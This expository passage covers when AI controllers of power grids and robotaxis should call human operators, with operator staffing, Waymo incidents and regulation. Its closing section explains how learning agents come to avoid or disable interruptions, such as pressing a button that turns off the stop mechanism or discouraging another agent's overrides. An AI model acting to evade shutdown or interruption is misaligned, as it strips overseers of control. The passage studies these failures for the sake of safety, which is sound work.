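Low confidence isn't always a good reason to call the operator, who may do no better. In research on learning to defer, a model learns when to make a decision itself and when to pass it to a person, using records of how well each has done on similar cases. Suppose a controller picks the right remedy for 60% of storm faults and 80% of maintenance faults, while the operator does so for 50% and 95%. If the controller called when it was least confident, it would call about storm faults, where the operator does worse. Training it to defer would lead it to call about maintenance faults instead. Grid operators see few emergencies, though, so a company would probably have to use a simulator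 to collect most of the records of their decisions.

### Three controllers and one operator

Each of several agents may see only part of the risk. Suppose A, B and C each observe a separate hazard with a 3% chance of causing the loss of 100. Each chance is below the threshold of 6.25%, so no agent calls the operator. But the chance that at least one hazard causes the loss is $1-0.97^3$, or 8.7%, which would justify a call.

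The opposite problem arises when all the agents observe the same hazard. If the hazard has a 10% chance of causing the loss, one call is worth 8 and costs 5. Three calls are still worth only 8 in total but cost 15, which is worse than not calling at all.

A company could let each controller call by itself, send all their estimates to one shared caller, or give them a shared budget of calls. This table shows the net gain from each arrangement compared with never calling:

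| | Three separate risks of 3% | One risk of 10% that all three see |
|---|---|---|
| Local calls | No call: 0 | Three calls: −7 |
| One shared caller | One call: 2 | One call: 3 |
| Shared budget with one call left | No call: 0 | One call: 3 |

The shared caller does best in both cases, but a fault in it could prevent all three controllers from reaching an operator. The company could guard against this by letting the controllers call an operator directly whenever they lose contact with the shared caller. A shared budget limits duplicate calls but doesn't combine the controllers' information, and one controller that calls too readily can use up the budget before another needs it.

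Controllers may also learn to leave the call to each other. Suppose all three run the same policy, see the same 10% risk and can't exchange messages. If each calls with probability $q$, the team's expected gain is

$$8\bigl(1-(1-q)^3\bigr)-15q$$

This is highest when $q$ is about 21%. The gain is then only 0.9, and 49% of the time no agent calls the operator. Such a team can do no better, so more training would not help.

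If the controllers have different roles, they can learn that only A calls, which raises the gain to 3. But this is a convention, like the others that jointly trained agents develop, and an update can break it. If the company replaced A with a version whose training partners had always made the calls, the calls might stop. A test of how well the new A relieves overloads would not reveal this.

Incident 2 could have gone unreported in a similar way. A, C and the new B had never trained together, so each could have estimated a near-zero chance of failure, which would have been accurate with its own training partners. A shared caller that only pooled these estimates would not have called the operator either. To detect the problem, it would have needed access to the controllers' planned actions early enough for an operator to respond.

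### Which call to answer first

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one person. Each agent lacks a piece of information, which it can search for or ask the person to provide. They prove that no score based on one task alone can always identify the question to answer first. Their example has an urgent task whose agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer itself, an ordinary task with a 10% chance, and a minor task that only the person can resolve. These are the total expected costs:

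| Tasks waiting | Answer urgent first | Answer ordinary first | Answer minor first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent and ordinary | 6.100 | 6.135 | – |
| All three | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

With two tasks, the person should answer the urgent question first. If a third, minor task is added, the person should answer the other question before the urgent one, because the urgent task's agent will probably find its own answer and leave the person free to deal with the minor task. In a control room, a call from a third agent could likewise change which of two other agents the operator should deal with first, even though nothing about those two has changed.

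To account for this, the calling rule needs another term, $\lambda$, for the harm that a call does by delaying other calls:

$$p \times L \times f > c + \lambda$$

Wang and colleagues calculate such a price for each pair of tasks, as the extra cost when the two share one person instead of having one each. If both agents can only wait for an answer, the price is the lower of their delay costs multiplied by the average wait for the person. For example, if delay costs one agent 4 per period and the other 1, and the person is available half the time, the less urgent agent waits an extra two periods and the price is 2. That price would raise the threshold in the grid example from 6.25% to 8.75% (7/80).

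In 864 synthetic cases, a policy based on these pairwise prices cost 0.07% more on average than the best possible policy, and 18% to 31% less than three standard rules for when to ask. The policy relies on a central controller that knows every agent's state, so the study did not test whether agents deciding separately would each leave it to another to call the operator. The questions in the study could also wait, though waiting added to the cost, whereas an overloaded line may disconnect in minutes.

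An agent with other useful work to do should sometimes ask the operator sooner, because the operator can answer while the agent works. In one of the study's examples, adding one unit of such work raised the chance that the operator had to answer from 50% to 75%, even though the agent behaved optimally in both cases. Letting agents withdraw a question can also increase the number of answers needed while lowering the total cost. A company that judges its controllers by how rarely they call could therefore reward the wrong behaviour.

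### The 2021 competition and its attention budget

An attention budget limits how often agents may call an operator. Each call uses up part of the budget, which refills over time. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition that tested such a budget. Each entrant submitted a single agent to run a whole simulated grid, so the competition did not test how several agents would share a budget. The grid had three alarm regions, and about once a day an automated opponent disconnected a line for two to eight hours.

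The agent could raise an alarm and name the region where it expected trouble. Its budget, $\alpha_t$, changed at every five-minute step:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\begin{cases}\alpha_t-1 & \text{if the agent raised an alarm}\\ \min(3,\ \alpha_t+1.5/288) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A day has 288 steps, so the budget recovered by 1.5 a day, up to a maximum of 3. An agent could raise three alarms in quick succession, but would then have to wait about 16 hours for another.

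An alarm counted if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before a failure, with 35 minutes as the ideal. Later alarms would leave an operator too little time to study the problem, and earlier ones were not specific enough. The agent scored 100 for a scenario without a failure and −200 for a failure without a valid alarm. For a failure with a valid alarm $d$ minutes from the ideal time, the published results fit

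$$100\left(1-\left(\frac{d}{25}\right)^2\right)\times F$$

where $F$ is 1 if the agent named the right region and about 0.67 if it did not. The formula printed in the paper falls linearly with $d$ instead, but RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alarmReward* has the same quadratic curve in a related training reward.

The best agent kept the grid running in 16 of 24 week-long scenarios and gave a valid alarm in five of its eight failures:

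| Best alarm before the failure | Score |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes (three failures) | −200 each |
| 20 minutes | 42.7 |
| 35 minutes | 66.7 |
| 35 minutes | 100 |
| 40 minutes | 64 |
| 45 minutes | 56 |

The three alarms at 10 minutes were too late to count. Only the score of 100 includes full credit for the region, so the agent located the trouble correctly in one of five cases. Guessing among three regions would do about as well, though five cases are too few to judge.

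The scoring gave entrants little reason to get better at naming the right region. An alarm at the ideal time improved the score from −200 to 66.7 even if it named the wrong region, and naming the right one added only another 33.3. A real operator with half an hour to find the problem might value the location far more.

The runner-up also survived 16 scenarios and raised valid alarms in four of its eight failures. It raised 0.78 alarms a day, compared with the winner's 0.63, and its budget was below 1 for 10% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the winner. In one scenario, it raised its last alarm 75 minutes before the failure, too early to count, and then ran out of budget. The winner searched for sequences of up to four actions and raised an alarm only if none of them would relieve an overload. The runner-up reacted more readily to overloads as they appeared.

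At 0.63 alarms a day, the winner would have raised roughly 80 during the test, or about 16 for each failure with a valid alarm. In the grid example, that ratio would be close to break-even. The competition did not penalize needless alarms directly, but each one used up some of the agent's budget. Because the budget could not rise above 3, an agent with a full budget lost little by raising an alarm. In terms of the calling rule, $\lambda$ was close to zero when the budget was full and rose as the budget ran down.

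The competition represented the operator only as a number, and an alarm did not bring any help. The results are therefore evidence about how well agents predict their own failures, but they can't show how often a person would have prevented the blackout, which the calling rule also depends on.

### Alarms for agents that act

Marot and colleagues also paired simple alarm rules with two other agents. One never acted. The other simulated possible remedies and applied the best. Both eventually failed in all 24 month-long scenarios, and this table shows how many of those failures had a valid alarm:

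| Alarm rule | Agent that never acts | Agent that applies remedies |
|---|---|---|
| A line is out and another is overloaded | 14 | 10 |
| As above, or simulating the loss of a line predicts an overload | 21 | 13 |

If an agent never acts, an overload with a line already out nearly always leads to failure, so a simple rule predicts failure well. An active agent resolves many of these overloads, so the same rule wastes the budget on problems the agent can handle and leaves too little for those it can't. Some failures also followed the opponent's attack so quickly that no alarm triggered by the attack could have come in time.

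An alarm rule therefore has to predict both what the agent will do next and what will happen to the grid. With jointly trained controllers, it has to predict what all of them will do. A rule tuned for controllers A, B and C might work badly after an update to B, even if the rule and the other two controllers haven't changed. The company should retest the alarms whenever it retests the controllers' other actions.

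Better control may make alarms harder to design. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) report an agent that kept a simulated grid with 14 substations running for 98.43% of the test period on average. Such an agent's few failures are probably harder to foresee than a weaker agent's, and they provide fewer examples for training an alarm.

### What changed in 2023

The 2023 competition required a different kind of warning. Artelys, which built one of the leading entries, explains in *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024) that agents had to raise an alert when they might not cope with a line failure in the next hour. They no longer had to guess whether the opponent would attack. The grid also grew to 118 substations in three zones, and an agent could act on each zone independently. Each entry was still a single controller overall, though Artelys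 built its own from several specialised agents under one coordinator.

RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward* gives the default rewards for training an agent to do this. The alert must come before the attack, and the outcome depends on whether a blackout follows within 12 steps, or one hour:

| | Blackout within the hour | No blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Alert before the attack | 2 | −1 |
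| No alert | −10 | 1 |

Sending an alert gains 12 points if a blackout follows and loses 2 if it does not. An agent trained on these rewards should therefore send one if it expects a blackout with probability $p$ such that

$$12p > 2(1-p)$$

or whenever $p$ is above 1/7, about 14%. Whoever sets the four rewards has chosen a calling threshold, perhaps without noticing. A company with the costs in the grid example would want a threshold of 6.25%, and would have to penalise missed warnings more heavily or needless ones less.

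RTE (2023) weighted the final score 60% for operating the grid, 25% for alerts and 15% for using renewable energy. The top three entries operated the grid about equally well, with scores between 59.44 and 61.93, but Artelys scored 61.13 for its alerts while the other two scored 48.97 and 46.55. An agent's skill at running a grid is therefore a poor guide to how well it detects its own limits. Artelys reports that it topped the leaderboard, but *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) lists it second.

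### When the operator does not answer

A controller also needs a plan for when no operator answers its call. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) draws this lesson from Electric Elves, an office system that ran at the University of Southern California for more than six months. Each user had a software agent named Friday that could reschedule meetings, among other tasks. An agent with adjustable autonomy changes how much it decides for itself as the situation changes.

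In the first version, a Friday agent that had learned to ask its user would wait indefinitely for an answer, while colleagues sat in a meeting room. The team then added a five-minute limit, after which the agent decided for itself. One agent reached the limit and wrongly cancelled the research group's weekly meeting. Another delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single decision to ask or act with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of steps. In their notation, $H(5)A$ means the human has five minutes to decide, and the agent decides if the human hasn't done so by then. A step marked $D$ changes the team's arrangements to allow more time, for example by postponing a meeting. In $HDA$, the agent asks the human, makes such a change if no answer comes, and decides for itself if there is still none.

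The agent chooses the strategy with the highest expected value. For asking a human and taking control back at time $T$, that value is

$$\int_0^T P(t)\bigl(Q_H(t)-W(t)\bigr)\,dt+\left(1-\int_0^T P(t)\,dt\right)\bigl(Q_A(T)-W(T)\bigr)$$

$P(t)$ is the probability density of an answer at time $t$, $Q_H$ and $Q_A$ are the expected quality of the human's and the agent's decisions, and $W$ is the loss to the whole team from waiting. The first term covers cases where the human answers in time, and the second covers cases where the agent has to decide.

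A grid controller could give the operator more time by asking generators to change their output, which might keep a line below its limit for another ten minutes. Suppose this costs 2 and raises the operator's chance of fixing the problem from 80% to 93%. The benefit is 13% of the expected loss, so with a possible loss of 100, the extra time is worthwhile if the chance of failure is above about 15%.

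The Electric Elves agents made many thousands of these decisions, and the team reports that the decisions were consistently sensible. Users still wanted some control, so Scerri and colleagues added constraints that could forbid an action or require the agent to hand a decision to a human. Similarly, a grid company might require any controller to call an operator before disconnecting customers, whatever the controller's estimate of the risk. An operator can also step in without being called, but interrupting agents that are still learning causes other problems.

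While A waits for the operator, B and C keep acting, and their actions may make the operator's answer useless by the time it arrives. If A never had to wait during training, B and C will also have had no practice at working with a paused partner. Joint training should therefore include simulated operators who answer late or not at all.

### Letting the operator choose from a list

Another approach leaves every intervention to the operator. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*, Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues (2023) adapted an agent that had won the 2022 grid competition. When the grid becomes unsafe, the agent searches for remedies and produces a ranked list in less than three seconds. The operator can test each remedy in a simulation before confirming one. The system is a prototype on a simulated grid.

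The operator can also set how strongly the agent favors switching over changing generators' output. In tests of day-ahead planning, a middle setting left 0.39% of the original congestion, while switching alone left 5.2%. The middle setting used about 20% of the output changes required without switching, and 57% of the switching operations required without output changes.

Fuxjäger and colleagues then tested switching plans against wind conditions that differed from the forecast. More than 75% of the actions still reduced congestion, but a few made it much worse than doing nothing would have. An operator choosing from the list would need to know which actions those were, so the researchers suggest adding a similar test to the tool.

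For jointly trained controllers, the list should rank combinations of actions. If A, B and C each proposed five actions, the operator would face 125 combinations, and their top proposals might not work together. Even with a good combined list, an operator who rejects the first choice and confirms the fourth may put the controllers in a situation that was rare in their training.

A list also does not remove the need to decide when to call, because something still has to detect that the grid is unsafe and every list takes up an operator's attention. An operator who has to approve dozens of lists a day may start confirming the first entry without testing it, and the company would then have signed decisions that involved little human judgment.

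### Whether current agents know when to ask

The most direct recent evidence comes from language models. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks and removed or obscured several pieces of essential information in each, 1,131 in total. An agent could ask questions of a human simulated by a language model, which answered only questions about the missing or obscured information.

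Given all the information, the models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks and about two thirds or more of the programming tasks within three attempts. When they had to ask for the missing information, the best model solved fewer than 40% of the database tasks and only about 10% of the programming tasks.

The benchmark measures recall, the share of gaps that an agent asked about, and precision, the share of its questions that concerned a real gap. It combines them into one score:

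$$\text{Ask-F1}=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

If an agent asks 50 questions and resolves four out of five gaps, its recall is 80% but its precision is only 8%, which gives a combined score of 14.5%. On the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex asked about 14% of the gaps and Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61%. Just over half of each model's questions were relevant. On the programming tasks, no model asked about more than 37% of the gaps. Stronger models released since then may do better.

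Agents often found gaps only after they had started work. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks but did not let it explore the data, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. Checking for missing information before a task begins would catch few of these gaps. Controllers might likewise recognise a dangerous combination of actions only after it had started to develop, leaving the operator less time to respond.

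Training can improve an agent's judgment about when to call an operator. Trinh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a smaller model for asking relevant questions about information that was actually missing. The model became better at asking and solved more tasks, and what it learned on one of two kinds of task carried over to the other. A grid company could try something similar in a simulator, rewarding calls that come in time to prevent a failure and penalizing all others.

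## Staffing the human side when many machines call at once

An agent with a good reason to call an operator may get no answer because hundreds of other agents are calling at the same time for the same reason. Robotaxi fleets are the best-documented case. Learned controllers drive the cars, which share a pool of operators and fail on public streets. The companies are not known to have trained the cars jointly, so the evidence covers how people cope with many callers but not how joint training changes the callers' behavior.

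### Seventy operators for 3,000 cars

In February 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 70 operators on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 cars for each operator, though some of the cars will be parked.

Waymo's operators respond to questions from the cars instead of watching them. When a car meets something ambiguous, software assigns its question to a free operator with the right training, who answers and returns to the pool. Questions range from whether a cabin is clean to which path leads around an obstacle. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo's head of operations, Ryan McNamara, describes the answers as advice that the car can use or reject, since it keeps control of the driving throughout.

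McNamara puts the average time between question and answer at "a matter of seconds". In the vast majority of cases, the car resolves the question itself before the operator answers. Waiting times therefore matter little on a normal day, but only while the cars can continue without an answer.

### The power cut of 20 December 2025

A fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an operator to confirm that it is safe to cross, and they wait for the reply. Waymo (2026) gave this timeline to the state regulator:

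| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 noon | The first signals fail, and the cars cross them without notable trouble |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own sites have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests rise far above their usual level, and operators take longer to answer |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up parking and recalling cars |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

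The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But the spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited at junctions until an operator responded. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment and had not yet adapted them to a larger fleet. An extra request causes little delay in a small fleet, but with hundreds of cars sending requests at once, the threshold for sending one should have been much higher.

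Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In the remaining cases, staff or emergency workers retrieved the car manually. The figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis reported by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, counts stops rather than cars, which averaged about two stops each. Some of the stops happened in ordinary congestion rather than at dark signals.

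The consequences were still serious. SFCTA reports 63 manual retrievals, an ambulance delayed for 40 minutes, and cars in the way of firefighters at two fires, one of them at the substation. A second queue formed on Waymo's telephone line for emergency services. City staff called it 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Waymo at first refused to tell the regulator the number of stops, calling it a trade secret, but disclosed it three weeks later.

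Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of self-driving cars, called the stoppage an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. That fairly describes the 55 minutes between the rise in requests and the suspension of service. But the software also determined how often the cars requested help and what they did while waiting, so the staffing level and the rule for requesting help were parts of the same design.

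A sudden rise in questions from Waymo's cars about dark traffic signals now triggers an alert. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had also increased training for the people who answer its emergency line and set up a system for deciding which problems to handle first. It would not say when it would have more staff.

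### Why averages mislead

Companies don't publish how often their cars ask for help, so the figures in this example are assumed. The average number of busy operators is

$$B = V \times r \times h$$

where $V$ is the number of vehicles, $r$ is the number of requests each one makes per hour, and $h$ is the time in hours that an operator spends on each request. If 3,000 vehicles each ask once an hour and each request takes 30 seconds, 25 of the 70 operators are busy.

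If the cars' requests for help are independent of one another, the number of busy operators will usually stay within about 10 of the average and will exceed 40 well under 1% of the time. The load varies proportionally less in a larger fleet, because one car's difficult hour tends to coincide with another's easy one. Based on these figures alone, 70 operators would seem to be plenty.

Suppose a power cut affects 1,000 of the cars. Each sends six requests an hour, and each request takes 60 seconds because the scene is harder to judge. The affected cars now need 100 operators, 12 times as many as before, and the other 2,000 need 16.7. That makes 116.7 in total, so with 70 operators the queue grows. The size of the fleet doesn't prevent this overload, because the requests from the affected cars all have the same cause.

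The queue eventually stops growing, but only because a waiting car can't send another request. If the operators answer the 2,000 unaffected cars first, 53.3 operators are left for the affected ones. An affected car drives for nine minutes and then needs an operator for one, so these operators can keep 533 cars going. At any moment, the other 467 will be waiting at junctions.

This calculation is too optimistic because it assumes that each car's requests are unaffected by the other cars. Stationary cars cause congestion, which gives other cars new reasons to stop. Requests from jointly trained grid controllers could also be linked. If the controllers share weights, a storm may make all of them uncertain at once. A controller that pauses for an answer also changes the line loads its partners observe, which may lead them to call too.

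### How many machines can one person supervise?

Robotics researchers have a simple estimate of this number, called fan-out. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich derive it from neglect time, for which a robot can work well without attention, and the time a person spends on it when it needs help:

$$\text{fan-out}=\frac{\text{neglect time}+\text{interaction time}}{\text{interaction time}}$$

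In the workload example, a car needs 30 seconds of help an hour on a normal day, so one operator can support 120 cars. During the power cut, an affected car needs one minute of help in every ten, so one operator can support only 10. At Waymo's actual ratio of about 43 cars per operator, operators would easily keep up on a normal day but fall far behind during the power cut.

Even the normal figure is too high, because it leaves out the time a car waits while the operator helps another car and the time the operator takes to understand each scene. Missy Cummings and Paul Mitchell included these delays in a study of simulated drones, *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), and their predictions of how many drones one person could control fell by up to 67%. The largest delays came from operators who had lost track of the situation and did not notice that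 a drone needed attention.

Waymo's cars avoid that delay by sending a request to an operator. But an operator who has not been watching a car has to understand its surroundings from scratch each time, which makes every answer slower or less reliable. The drone results therefore can't be used to set the ratio of operators to robotaxis, and they are even less suited to power grids, where one bad answer may affect a whole region.

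A legal limit on the number of cars per operator would be easy to check, but a fleet could meet it and still have too few operators when many cars need help at once. For example, a fleet with 43 cars per operator would meet a limit of 50 even during a power cut. A better test would be how long cars wait for an operator when a large part of the fleet needs help at the same time. Companies could measure this in a drill.

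### Comparing the remedies

We can also use the assumed figures to roughly compare ways of dealing with the queue. For batch answers, suppose 300 junctions are dark and an operator checks each for one minute every ten minutes.

| Remedy | Operators kept busy | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Batch answers: one reply for all cars at a junction | 46.7 | A wrong answer reaches many cars |
| Fleet-wide rule: affected cars ask once an hour instead of six times | 33.3 | Cars lose a check in unusual conditions |
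| Safe default: a car acts after waiting one minute | 70 | Over 40% of affected cars' questions go unanswered |
| Reserve staff | 116.7 | At least 47 more trained people must start quickly |
| Parking 467 of the affected cars | 70 | Passengers lose their rides |

Waymo has mainly chosen the fleet-wide rule, which saves the most work. The rule depends on someone noticing the power cut and marking the right area, which is why the new alert matters. It would not help in an event nobody had anticipated, such as a flood that made familiar roads look strange to every car.

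A safe default works only if it suits the question. Waiting for an answer is sensible behind a school bus but not in the middle of a junction. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* that a driverless truck should carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if its request gets no answer. Waymo's cars can likewise find a place to pull over if they lose their connection. On 20 December, however, the connection still worked and the answers were merely late, so the cars waited where they were.

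Reserve staff are the most flexible remedy. Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who called the March hearing, asked Waymo for a workforce that could expand in emergencies. But Waymo trains and certifies its operators for each type of request, so it couldn't recruit 47 people on the evening of a blackout. It could, however, train other employees in advance to answer the one question that becomes common in a blackout.

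Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, monitors how busy its operators are and can add staff, move work to another centre or reduce the number of cars available. Moving work helps when one centre is overloaded, but not when all of them share a single queue, while reducing the number of cars always helps. In the example, if a company didn't park 467 cars, the same number would be waiting at junctions, so it would lose less than it seems by suspending service early.

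### When the operator gives the wrong answer

An operator's fast answer can still be wrong. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with no passengers stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas. The bus was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms extended. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent an operator in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The operator replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there were no crashes.

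The incident shows the limits of letting a car reject an operator's advice. This car had correctly stopped, and the wrong answer removed its reason for staying stopped. A car can reject a path that would hit a cyclist it has detected, but it sends a question like this one because its own reading of the scene is uncertain, so it has little basis for rejecting the answer. Treating the operator as the only safeguard, and then as the only culprit, would create a moral crumple zone.

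Waymo could require a second operator to confirm any answer that lets a car pass a possible school bus. Confirming every answer this way would be expensive. In the workload example, it would raise the number of busy operators from 25 to 50 on a normal day, and the number needed during the power cut from 116.7 to 233.3. The company would therefore have to reserve second confirmations for the few questions where a mistake could injure someone.

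The safety board has not yet determined the probable cause, and it doesn't say in its preliminary report how busy the operator was. It is also investigating similar incidents in Austin, so one wrong answer can't explain them all. Waymo recalled its cars' software in December 2025 to correct the problem. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents came after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished updating the cars. On 9 November 2026, the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate.

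### What the companies told Senator Markey

In February and March 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey's staff questioned seven companies about the remote operators who help their cars. According to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, all seven refused to disclose how often the operators help. The office also found no federal standards for this work.

The companies also differed widely in latency, the time a signal takes to travel between car and operator. Typical one-way figures ranged from 100–140 milliseconds at May Mobility to 300 at Motional for signals from the car. May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds and Zoox's was 333. Waymo reported 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad, while Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. The Markey report cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges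 that no research has set a limit for remote advice.

That difference matters because most of these operators don't drive the cars. Tesla's can, but only as a last resort and at up to 10 miles per hour. For an operator who answers questions, a tenth of a second of transmission delay is trivial compared with the minutes some cars spent in the queue on 20 December, which latency figures leave out. Regulators would learn more from the time between a request and a usable answer, especially on the worst days.

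Waymo was the only company with operators overseas. About half of its operators work in the Philippines and need a local driving licence rather than an American one. Markey's report calls this an unprecedented risk. McNamara replies that these operators receive training in local American road rules, and that only staff in the United States handle the most complex tasks. The operator in the Austin incident was in Michigan, which makes the report's two possible explanations, a missing American licence or a slow connection, less likely.

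Waymo argues that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, since the cars resolve most questions without help. That may be true, but the number is essential for judging whether the company has enough operators. Outsiders would also need to know how long each answer takes and how many requests arrive together before they could replace the assumptions in the workload example with facts. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Cummings said the power cut showed a need to regulate remote assistance.

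### California's rules and the freeway ban

California has since gone further than the federal government, with new rules that its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted on 28 April 2026. The rules set licensing and training requirements for remote operators and require companies to report when their vehicles become immobilised, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Companies must also answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, and local officials can close areas to the cars during emergencies.

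The 30-second rule deals with the city's 53-minute hold, but it covers only calls from people, so a company could obey it and still leave hundreds of cars waiting for an operator. The DMV's new power to limit a company's fleet size may be more useful, because the DMV could use it to tie the number of cars on the road to the number of requests operators can handle at once.

The DMV restricted Waymo for a different reason. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that on 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, and that the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety".

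Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May over construction zones, and resumed them in late July after updating its software. According to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026), the ban will last until the company shows that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they are meant to handle. The DMV's stated reasons concern the cars' behaviour, not the answers operators gave them. If the cars failed to recognise the closure, more staff would not have helped, because nothing would have prompted the cars to call an operator.

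Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets, and on 20 November it recalled its software again. Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that this recall covers closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person is directing traffic, as often happens during a power cut. Waymo still provides over half a million trips a week on ordinary streets, and it still tests on freeways with a trained specialist behind the wheel of each car.

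## Interrupting, overriding and constraining agents that go on learning

When an operator overrides an agent that is still learning, the override becomes part of its experience, and the agent may learn to avoid situations in which operators intervene. The agents learning alongside it may also learn from the override, even if nobody has interrupted them.

### How a stop button changes what an agent learns

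*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and bring it in, so it gets no reward. Going outside is worth only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers value the outdoor work more.

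Their remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own policy instead of an event in its environment. In state $s$, the agent chooses action $a$ with probability

$$\theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{INT}(a\mid s)+(1-\theta_t I(s))\,\pi(a\mid s)$$

Here $\pi$ is its ordinary policy and $\pi^{INT}$ is its behaviour during an interruption, such as standing still. $I(s)$ is 1 if the state calls for an interruption and 0 if not, and $\theta_t$ is the probability that the agent obeys. The agent is safely interruptible if, whatever the pattern of interruptions, $\theta_t$ can rise towards 1 while

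$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\bigl(V^*_t-V^{\pi}_t\bigr)=0$$

$V^*_t$ is the value of the best possible policy, and $V^{\pi}_t$ is the value of the agent's ordinary policy. Both are calculated from the situation the agent has reached, on the assumption that nobody will interrupt it again. The agent therefore obeys interruptions but learns the task as though each interruption were the last.

Q-learning meets this definition if the agent explores enough, but a similar method called Sarsa does not. After each action, the two methods move their estimates towards different targets:

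$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a_{\text{next}})$$

Q-learning updates an action's value using the best action available in the next state. Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next, so if an operator forces a poor one, the action before it also loses value. In one of Orseau and Armstrong's examples, an agent can earn a reward of 0.9 per step in a place where nobody interrupts it, or 1 per step by moving to a place where interruptions are common. Without interruptions, moving has the higher value, 2 against 1.8. If the agent obeys at least half of the interruptions, the value of moving falls below 1.75, and Sarsa learns to stay away. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by updating Sarsa with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

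They left open whether methods that adjust a policy directly can be repaired as easily. This gap is serious for jointly trained control systems, because COMA and the learning agents in de Mol and colleagues' grid design use such methods.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike and colleagues, 2017) turned the idea into a test. An agent has to pass through a corridor where an interruption stops it half the time, unless it first detours to press a button that disables the interruption. An agent that presses the button fails. *Parenting* (2019) describes an agent that learned from people's judgments instead of a reward for speed and did not press the button in any of 100 trials. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) uses a changed layout in which an interruption depends only on where the agent is, not on what happened earlier. All of these tests use a single agent, so they can't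 show what an agent's partners would learn.

### Learning from someone else's interruptions

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam is in the front car and Bob is in the one behind, which can't overtake. Both cars keep learning, with a reward for arriving quickly and a penalty for following too closely. The trouble develops in four steps:

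1. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars and costs them reward.
2. When Bob's car is very close, Adam is afraid of a collision and doesn't brake.
3. Bob's car therefore earns more by following too closely, despite the penalty.
4. When there is snow on the road and Adam really needs to brake, he can't do so safely.

Adam's controls still work, and Bob has never interrupted his own car. The change would look like progress in a log of overrides, because Adam brakes less and less often.

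Orseau and Armstrong's definition doesn't carry over to this case. It compares an agent with the best possible policy, but in a group the best policy for one agent depends on the others, which are also changing. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore protect the learning process instead of its final result. Their definition, dynamic safe interruptibility, has two conditions:

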